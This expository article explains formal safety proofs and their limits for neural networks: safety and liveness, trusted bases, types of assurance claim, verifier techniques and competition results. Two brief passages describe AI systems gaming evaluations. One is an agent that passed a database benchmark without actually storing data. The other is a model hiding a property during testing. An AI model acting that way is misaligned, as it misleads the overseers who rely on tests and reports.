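# What "provably correct" can mean for the safety of learned systems

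## What a safety property is and what a proof of one establishes

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a specified bad event cannot happen in any run of a computer system. By the 1970s computer scientists had a standard way to write such proofs for simple programs, and they have since written them for compilers and operating systems. Whether the same methods can work for machine-learned systems is a newer question. Companies and researchers now describe some of these systems as "provably safe" or "provably correct", and how much that claim establishes depends on definitions that are mostly older than modern AI.

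A learned system has at least one component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are what the developers want. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such networks as programs that emerge from data. People use them when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing the outputs from the inputs.

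ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark for proofs about neural networks, is an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. It takes five measurements of the distance and angles between the aircraft and an intruder and the speed of each, and outputs one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". In a conventional controller, an engineer could point to the lines of code that handle an intruder directly ahead. In the network, thousands of weights jointly produce the output for that case, and no single weight deals specifically with intruders.

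Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say the difficulty arises because developers arrive at the behaviour experimentally, using a large but limited training set, and the inner workings stay opaque. Good results on the examples show little about other inputs, even very close ones. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can alter how a network classifies it. Reading the program is at least a start for ordinary software, but it reveals very little about a network, so a claim about what the network does in all cases needs some other support.

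### Safety, liveness and properties of sets of runs

The theory starts with a run, which is a sequence of states. A state is the value of every variable at one moment. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, uses Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers as his first example. With x starting at 12 and y at 16, the algorithm repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The run is (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4), (4, 4), and the answer is 4.

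In this theory, a property is the set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if every run it could produce is in the set. Lamport admits that he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time, and extensive testing can achieve that for many programs. He wants the stricter standard for programs made of several processes running at once, because the processes can interleave in an enormous number of orders and testing reaches only a tiny fraction of them.

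Lamport (1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For a lift, "the doors never open between floors" is a safety property, and "after every call the lift eventually arrives" is a liveness property.

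*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the usual formal definitions of safety and liveness. Here σ is a whole run, σᵢ is its first i states, α is any finite beginning of a run, and β is any continuation.

- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

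A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it. If the lift doors open between floors, for example, the run is bad whatever follows. That moment also gives a protective mechanism something to block. By contrast, no finite record can violate a liveness property, such as the lift eventually arriving, because a lift that hasn't come in an hour may still come.

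Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Any violation of "the lift arrives within two minutes of every call" occurs at a definite moment, provided the state includes a clock.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness of a program, for instance, combines the safety property "it never stops with a wrong answer" with the liveness property "it stops". Lamport points out that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Similarly, a lift whose doors never open satisfies the requirement that they never open between floors. A proof of safety alone therefore does not show that a system is useful.

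The standard way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a statement that is true in every state of every run. For Euclid's algorithm the invariant is that x and y have the same greatest common divisor as the two original numbers. The proof takes three checks:

1. The invariant holds at the start, when x and y are the original numbers.
2. Each step preserves it, because subtracting the smaller number from the larger leaves their common divisors unchanged.
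3. The invariant excludes the bad event. The algorithm stops only when x equals y, and the greatest common divisor of a number with itself is that number, so the algorithm cannot stop with a wrong answer.

These checks cover every pair of starting numbers and runs of any length, which no number of tests could do. Proving liveness requires a different argument, based on a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. Here x + y falls at every step and stays positive, so the algorithm must stop.

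Some requirements can't be checked one run at a time. The main example in Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) is secrecy. One form of secrecy, noninterference, requires that the commands of users with a high clearance don't affect what users with a low clearance can observe. To check a run against this requirement, we have to know whether the system also has another run, without the secret commands, that looks the same to the low-clearance users.

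Their smallest example is a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that they not depend on the secret. If a programmer then narrows the choice so that the program always outputs the secret bit, every run of the new version was already a possible run of the old one. Any property of single runs that held before therefore still holds, but the program now reveals the secret.

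Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on whole sets of runs a hyperproperty. An example is a bound on the mean response time over all runs, because one slow run may be acceptable if the rest are fast. Cordeiro and colleagues class global robustness of neural networks as a hyperproperty too. It requires, roughly, that any two nearby inputs give nearby outputs, so checking it means comparing pairs of runs.

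AI researchers often use "safety" more loosely than this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative guarantees, notes that it uses the word for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not in the strict sense of formal methods. In the strict sense, a system can satisfy a safety property and still do harm that the property does not cover.

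### Specifications, world models and the trusted base

A specification is the precise statement of the property that someone wants to prove, enforce or test. For a neural network f it commonly has two parts, a condition on the input and a condition on the output:

for every input x, if Pre(x) then Post(f(x)).

One specification for ACAS Xu requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. To use this in a proof, engineers translate "directly ahead" and "moving towards" into numerical intervals on the five measurements. The specification then covers every combination of values inside those intervals, including those that appear in no training example.

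That specification covers only the network's outputs. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they turn, how soon the pilot reacts and how large the sensor errors are, so a proof about collisions needs a mathematical description of these things, called a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, it is possible to verify relations between inputs and outputs, but not between inputs and outcomes. They ask only that the model be detailed enough to express the specification, not that it describe the whole world. Where people are involved, they suggest that the model include a set of actions a person might take, and that the proof cover all of them.

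Designers also state an operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work and for which they claim its guarantees. For a self-driving car, these might be certain roads, in certain weather, below a certain speed. A proof that covers only dry motorways gives no guarantee about driving on snowy ones, even if the car drives well on them.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including the software that checks the proof. The best-documented example comes from ordinary software. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps the other programs apart, and its developers have machine-checked proofs that about 10,000 lines of its code behave exactly as the specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what those proofs take for granted. On ARM processors the list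 includes:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code;
- about 1,200 lines of code that run when the machine starts;
- hardware that works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with;
- devices with direct access to memory that do not overwrite the kernel.

The developers also assume that the proof checker handled this proof correctly and that the underlying logic is consistent, though they think the assumptions above are much more likely to fail. For some processors, they don't have to assume the compiler is correct, because a separate tool verifies the compiled machine code.

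Experience with seL4 supports this list. In the more than 15 years after completing the main proof in 2009, its developers found no functional-correctness defect in the verified code, but they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

### Verifiers, verification and validation

A verifier is a procedure, usually a program, that takes a system and a specification and tries to establish whether the system meets the specification. A sound verifier never reports that a system meets a specification when it doesn't. A complete verifier confirms every specification that the system meets. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always outputs "not proved" is sound and one that always outputs "proved" is complete.

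A verifier used for safety must be sound, because an unsound one can pass a system that fails. It can be incomplete, though this sometimes leaves the user with "unknown" about a system that is in fact fine, which is annoying and can be expensive.

For programs in general, no verifier that always finishes can have both qualities. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out any procedure that decides, for arbitrary programs, a nontrivial property of what they compute. The theorem does not rule out such a verifier for ordinary trained networks, because they perform a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. The main obstacle for neural network verifiers is computing time. These tools try to find a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition of the specification and breaks the second, or to prove that none exists.

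Engineers use "verification" to mean showing that a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean finding out whether the specification is the right one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but they do not say this of validation, which compares a formal text with what people need from the system. They want engineers to write requirements as changes that the system should bring about in its surroundings, and to derive a specification of the system's own behaviour from those requirements. They judge that identifying the assumptions about the surroundings that the requirements depend on is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the job.

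NASA's software engineering handbook describes validation as checking that a project has defined the right behaviours. The seL4 developers still test code that they have proved correct, partly to check whether the specified behaviour is what they intended.

For general-purpose AI, the gap can be very wide. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A team could instead specify that the chatbot never outputs any word from a fixed list, and could verify that perfectly, but this specification would fail validation badly because it doesn't capture "no harmful advice".

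### Conditional and unconditional claims

Every proof of the kind described so far has the same form:

**Given assumptions A and model M, system S satisfies property P.**

| | Euclid's algorithm | Collision-avoidance network | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the subtraction procedure | the trained network | the kernel's C code |
| P | never stops with a wrong answer | never outputs "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder dead ahead | never departs from its specification |
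| M | whole-number arithmetic | the network's own arithmetic | a formal model of the C language and the machine |
| A | nothing else changes x or y | the network on board computes the same function as the one in the proof | the assembly code, start-up code and hardware work correctly |

A proof depends on assumptions even when they seem too obvious to write down. Lamport observes that Euclid's algorithm will give wrong answers if the operating system can change x and y while the algorithm runs. Cordeiro and colleagues report that verifiers work on a translated copy of the network, and that proofs may use exact real numbers where the training software uses rounded ones.

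A conditional claim is the whole sentence, "if these assumptions hold, the property holds", and this is what a proof establishes. An unconditional claim is "the property holds of this running system". The difference is easy to see with a door:

*A locksmith proves that a lock opens only for the right key.*
*A builder fits the lock to a door with a weak hinge, and a burglar pushes the door in.*

The locksmith's proof is still valid, since the lock never opened for a wrong key. The false claim was that nobody could get through the door without the right key. That claim depended on the hinge being sound as well as on the proof, and we learn whether a hinge is sound by inspecting it. Safety engineers combine proofs with evidence from inspections, tests, measurements and operating records in structured arguments called assurance cases.

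In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer concluded from this difference that program verification is impossible in principle. He argued that a program sits in the memory of a physical computer, so a proof about the program in the abstract cannot guarantee what the machine will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, dismisses that conclusion. Paulson created Isabelle, the proof software on which the seL4 proofs mainly rest. The seL4 developers accept Fetzer's premise and write that if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the predictions of their proof no longer apply. They claim instead that the proof reduces the work of trusting the kernel from examining many thousands of lines of code to examining a short list of specific assumptions.

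## Different claims made with the words "provably correct"

Suppose a company sells a delivery drone that a neural network steers, and advertises that the drone "provably" stays out of the closed airspace around airports. The company could mean any of six things:

- A network proof: for every combination of sensor readings in a stated range, the network steers away from the boundary.
- A filter proof: whatever the network outputs, a safety filter prevents the crossing. A safety filter is a simple component that checks a learned component's proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe.
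- An output certificate: each route that the network plans comes with its own proof that the route stays outside.
- A probability bound: given a mathematical model of wind and navigation errors, the chance of a crossing on any one flight is at most one in a million.
- A statistical estimate: the drone has made 10,000 flights without a crossing, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 3 in 10,000.
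- A test record: hired pilots spent a month trying to lure the drone across the boundary and failed.

The last two involve no proof that the drone stays out. People still call such systems proven, the way they call an engine with a long service record proven.

In the table, f is the network as a mathematical function, D is a set of inputs, M is a world model, and T is the finite set of situations the testers tried.

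| Claim | Logical form | Object | Main assumptions | Effect of one counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network proof | for every x in D, f(x) has property P | one trained network | the verifier is sound; the deployed network computes f | an x in D for which f breaks P shows that the proof is wrong |
| Filter proof | for every controller π, and every run of π with the filter in M, the bad event never happens | the filter and its connections | every relevant action passes through the filter; the sensors work; M is accurate | a bad event shows that the proof or an assumption is wrong; a bad proposal from the network shows neither |
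| Output certificate | the checker accepts this output y with certificate c; for all inputs, outputs and certificates, acceptance implies the property | one output | the checker works correctly | an accepted output without the property discredits the checker and all its certificates |
| Probability bound | the probability of the bad event, over runs in M, is at most δ | the system together with M | the probabilities in M are right | none, if δ is above zero; too many failures discredit M |
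| Statistical estimate | whatever the true failure rate, the method gives a correct upper limit for at least 95% of samples | the running system in the sampled conditions | the sample resembles real use; the system stays the same | the upper limit rises |
| Test record | for every x in T, the testers saw no failure | the running system on those occasions | the testers would have recognised a failure | a failure outside T leaves the record true but weakens the case for relying on it |

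### Proofs about networks, filters and single outputs

A network proof covers one network and a large, often infinite, set of inputs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the standard version for image classifiers as

for every x in D, f(x) ≥ 0.

For a photograph that the network labels "stop sign", D is the set of all images within a small fixed distance of it, and f(x) lists how far the "stop sign" score exceeds the score of each other label. If none of these numbers is negative anywhere in D, no change to the photograph within that distance can give another label a higher score than "stop sign".

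The f in this formula uses exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász and colleagues give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³, so the expression equals 0 when computed from left to right but 1 when the subtraction is done first. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a chosen computing environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A deployed network can therefore assign the wrong labels even though the theorem about f is true.

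A filter proof covers every possible network, so the developer can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof, whereas a network proof applies only to the weights it was written for. In exchange, the filter proof depends on other parts of the system. If the drone's position sensor is wrong, or a command reaches the motors without passing through the filter, the proof no longer guarantees safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest some near-term uses with fairly simple specifications, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

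An output certificate covers even less than a network proof, since it applies to only one output. But it can be much easier to get, because only the checker has to be right. The system that produces the output can be completely opaque, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker. If the network plans a bad route and can't produce a valid certificate, the drone stays on the ground. This causes delays, and the claim doesn't cover how often they will happen.

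### Bounds, estimates and test records

A probability bound is a theorem about a model that contains probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example with redundant components. If a car has two sensors that each miss an obstacle at most one time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss it at most one time in a million. The multiplication is certain, but it relies on independence, which is an assumption about the world. If the same fog blinds both sensors, they could both miss the obstacle as often as one time in 1,000.

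The paper also gives a formula for a model that might be wrong. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, we should believe the system will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%, so even a valid proof can give only a weak guarantee.

A statistical estimate starts from observations of the running system. A 95% confidence level means that if many teams used the same method on separate samples, at least 95% of their upper limits would be correct. A team can therefore get a wrong upper limit through bad luck even when all its assumptions hold, which can't happen with a valid proof of a bound.

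Some developers make only a comparative claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a marginal safety claim and gives the example that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant benchmarks. The evidence is usually still an estimate or a test record, compared with that of an older system. If the older system was dangerous, the newer one can meet the claim and still be dangerous.

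A record of past tests justifies trust in a system only on the assumption that the testers would probably have found a serious failure if there were one. That assumption is sometimes weak. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety claims that AI governance now requires, raises the harder problem that a model that hides a property during evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had it. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

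### Published scales

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a verifier produces from a world model and a specification. They set three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
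3. The world model covers all the future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification.

The formal version is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. For each state and action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system is guaranteed safe if V's result for π and m lies in a permissible set.

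The guarantee can be a proof, a sound bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimated bound that converges with more computing time, so "guaranteed safe" covers several rows of the table above. Whether anyone can build good enough world models and specifications for general-purpose AI is in dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes current methods for quantitative guarantees as neither common nor practical for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models.

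Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component on a separate scale. In the table, "black-box" means that people can't follow the inner workings, or that a test tool doesn't use them. Fuzzing is automated testing in which a tool chooses new inputs based on how the system handled earlier ones.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions stay implicit | none | no quantitative guarantee |
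| 1 | trained black-box simulator | a pool of human judges | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | learned generator of causal models, which people can test against human-made ones | natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | randomised tests built from a template |
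| 4 | models verified as sound simplifications of physical law | formal logic with neural networks standing for some human concepts | black-box fuzzing |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | formal parts that AI writes and people audit | fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
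| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | the same, trying the most suspicious areas first |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | sound bound on the failure probability, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at level 8 or above. They allow one system to mix levels, such as a very rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby. They rank each option by how much safety it would give "if successfully implemented", so the levels describe what a team is attempting. The team needs separate evidence to show that it has succeeded.

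Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of safety arguments, based on how much each relies on the learned component. At one end, which they call the dependability perspective, engineers consider near-complete understanding of a learned component infeasible, so they rely on simpler, conventionally engineered guards around it. At the other end, the trustworthy perspective, engineers seek assurance about the learned component itself. A filter proof is close to the dependability end and a network proof to the trustworthy end. Many real systems fall in between, because the guard needs to perceive its surroundings. A filter that keeps a drone out of closed airspace can work from a map and a position sensor, but one that keeps a car away from cyclists has to recognise cyclists, usually with another neural network.

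The 2026 paper *Toward High-Assurance AI* proposes a ladder of assurance claims about execution, bounded properties and real-world safety. For the drone, an execution claim might be that the approved network really ran on yesterday's flight. A bounded-property claim might be that this network steers away from the boundary for every reading in a stated range, and a real-world-safety claim might be that the drone won't endanger aircraft. A network proof has to assume the execution claim, which none of the six claims in the first table establishes. The paper lists verifiable computation and hardware attestation among the techniques that could supply evidence about deployed systems. According to the paper, none of the techniques it covers is ready for production use at frontier scale.

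*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades individual safeguards as present, designed, observed or verified. A safeguard is "observed" when its measured effectiveness meets thresholds that the evaluators set in advance, and "verified" when an independent party has checked the evidence that it does. "Verified" requires no mathematical proof. A filter with a correct proof but no measurements would be graded "designed" at most, although the same proof would be at level 9 or 10 on the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

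### Why one line from "tested" to "proved" misleads

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for cases where an evaluator accepts a program that breaks the stated requirements in some situation the world model allows. A sound proof closes this gap when the system, the property and the world model are all fixed.

They describe two further gaps that a proof leaves open, one between the requirements and what people want, and the other between the model and the world. In their example, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent made it six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test. But the benchmark used predictable values, which the new program regenerated on demand instead of storing. A more realistic benchmark would have narrowed the gap between the model and the world,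 but would not have added the missing requirement that a database must store what its users give it. A machine-checked proof against the same requirements and model would not have closed either gap.

So a system can move much closer to "proved" on one scale without moving on another. Two extreme cases show how wrong a single ranking can be.

In the earlier example of the chatbot that provably never outputs a word from a fixed list, the verifier is at level 9 or 10, and the specification, a hand-written rule for a limited property, is at level 3. On a literal reading, the example even reaches level 5 for world models, because the rule holds whatever the world is like. Yet the proof gives almost no information about whether the chatbot will give harmful advice.

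Proofs of weak properties also turn up in ordinary work. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the standard example of a tool confirming that every request is followed by an acknowledgment, only because the system never generates any requests. Better evidence now comes from language models that write programs together with proofs, a use of output certificates. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced one such pipeline using Claude Opus 4.7 and Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets the conditions written alongside it. On a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a condition on the output that referred to a definition in a specification, and 94.7% had no condition on the output at all. For those, the verifier had proved properties such as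 that the program stops, but nothing general about its answers.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a condition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so a missing reference doesn't by itself show that a proof is empty. A reference doesn't show that the proof is useful, either. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their own pipeline, every accepted program has a proof tied to its specification, but 11% of these programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests.

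Other studies have also found flawed specifications, though at varying rates. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that, in a small random sample of successful machine-verified programs, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that were poor translations of the originals. *DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs both provably satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input. This freedom is sometimes harmless, as when a route planner may return either of two equally short routes. But the paper also reports that an earlier tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass verification.

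The other extreme is a weak bound on something people care about a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same operating domain. (For 95% confidence, the limit would be about three per million.) The car has no explicit world model (level 0), human drivers judge when it is unsafe (level 1), and the verifier is an ad hoc test (level 1).

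This estimate would no longer apply if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars once they were used to them, which Dalrymple and colleagues point out may happen. A software update could also invalidate it. Still, the test used the real car on real roads, so it could have revealed faults in the sensors, compiler or brakes. A proof about the network assumes that these work. A rough limit on how often the car fails is more useful to someone deciding whether to get into it than a perfect proof about a property that hardly matters.

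A sound bound can be uninformative. Level 9 requires only that the true failure probability be no higher than the verifier's figure, so a verifier that always outputs "at most 100%" satisfies it. Unlike the scales alone, the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI addresses this by requiring the result to lie in a permissible set, and it also excludes the word list because the list does not encode society's criteria for acceptable risk.

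Rating each system by its lowest score doesn't solve the problem, because the word list's lowest score is 3 and the car's is 0, so the trivial proof still ranks higher. Taking the minimum can mislead even when all the scores measure the same thing. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao offers it as a cautious rule for combining robustness scores, so if two models with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, the combination gets 0.6. But a majority vote of three models that are each right on 60% of inputs can be right on only 40%. This happens if all three are right on the same 40% and exactly one is right on each remaining input.

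## Proving a property of a trained neural network

To prove a property of a network, a verifier has to cover every allowed input without trying them one by one. Verifiers work best on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron therefore has only two simple behaviors. Verification is still difficult because a network has many neurons, and each may output its sum for some allowed inputs and 0 for the rest.

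### Bounds and branches

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number with a range and works forward through the network:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
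2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 3.

The proof fails because 3 is more than 2.5, even though the property is true. h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while h₂ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1. No input does both, but the ranges for h₁ and h₂ don't show that the neurons share their inputs.

The verifier can recover this information by splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

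- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so the verifier has proved that y never exceeds 2. It didn't have to split on the second neuron, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. In this method, called branch-and-bound, the verifier computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats this on each part until it has settled every part or run out of time.

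The best tools also use linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals and often make a split unnecessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the standard version, called CROWN. It bounds each neuron by a formula in the original inputs, so that terms can still cancel. When the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the straight line that joins its values at those two ends. In the example this gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Since h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂, it follows that

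y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The linear bound is just tight enough to prove the property. The stronger property "y is at most 2.4" is also true, but the bound is too loose to prove it, so the verifier would have to split.

Interval bounds get looser quickly as networks get deeper. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two graphics processors, which forced them to use intervals instead of linear bounds at some inner layers. When no inner layers used intervals, the final bounds changed by less than a millionth. In four-layer networks the bounds changed by 2 to 6, and in a six-layer network by more than 700. The bounds were still sound, but one that is off by 700 is unlikely to prove anything useful.

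Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can run for long enough. Once the verifier has fixed the sign at every neuron, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. But each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

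### Why exact verification is hard

Better programming probably won't remove this explosion in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, when they introduced an early verifier called Reluplex, that deciding exactly whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete.

The proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. One such network has an input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a neuron for each clause. The neuron for "a or b or not c" is ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false (a and b are 0 and c is 1) and 0 otherwise.

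The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a penalty for those. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) works because it is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The verifier's task is to prove that the sum of all the clause neurons and penalties is always above 0. A counterexample would be an input that makes the sum exactly 0, which is a choice of true and false values that satisfies the whole formula. A fast verifier that always gave the right answer would therefore be a fast method for solving 3-SAT, and so every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

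The theorem is about the worst case. Unless P = NP, it rules out a complete verifier that is fast on every network, but verifiers can still solve particular instances. For example, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, includes 100 tasks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's neurons at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the standard form in 2019. It starts from any classifier f and defines a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to it many times and returns the label that f gives most often. If f gives the leading label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the image of size less than

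σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. If f labels all of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph "stop sign", then p is at least 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified size is about 0.62. An attacker could put a change of that size entirely into one pixel value, but if they spread it evenly over an image with 150,000 values, each would change by less than half of one brightness step.

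The 0.1% allows for an unlucky sample of noise and is unrelated to how likely an attack is. Someone who certifies 10,000 images this way should allow for about ten false certificates. The theorem applies to g, so it gives no guarantee for the original network f run without the noise. However, f can have any architecture, and the computing time depends only on how long f takes to run.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

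VNN-COMP gives the best public picture of what verifiers can do. Its benchmarks consist of tasks, each with one network, one property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won in both years.

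In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That figure doesn't estimate the chance of verifying a network picked at random, because people propose benchmarks with the tools in mind, and a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 46%.

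Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. When researchers first attempted them, the tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 47. A new benchmark tests whether the same kind of network is monotonic, which roughly means that its output always moves in one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50 of its tasks.

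These proofs cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. For image classifiers, researchers usually prove only local robustness, meaning that the label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than some small ε. An ε of 2/255 allows a change of two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Even this is hard to prove for an ordinary network, so researchers use certified training, which also rewards the network for good worst-case bounds.

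Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly labeled images for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
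|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

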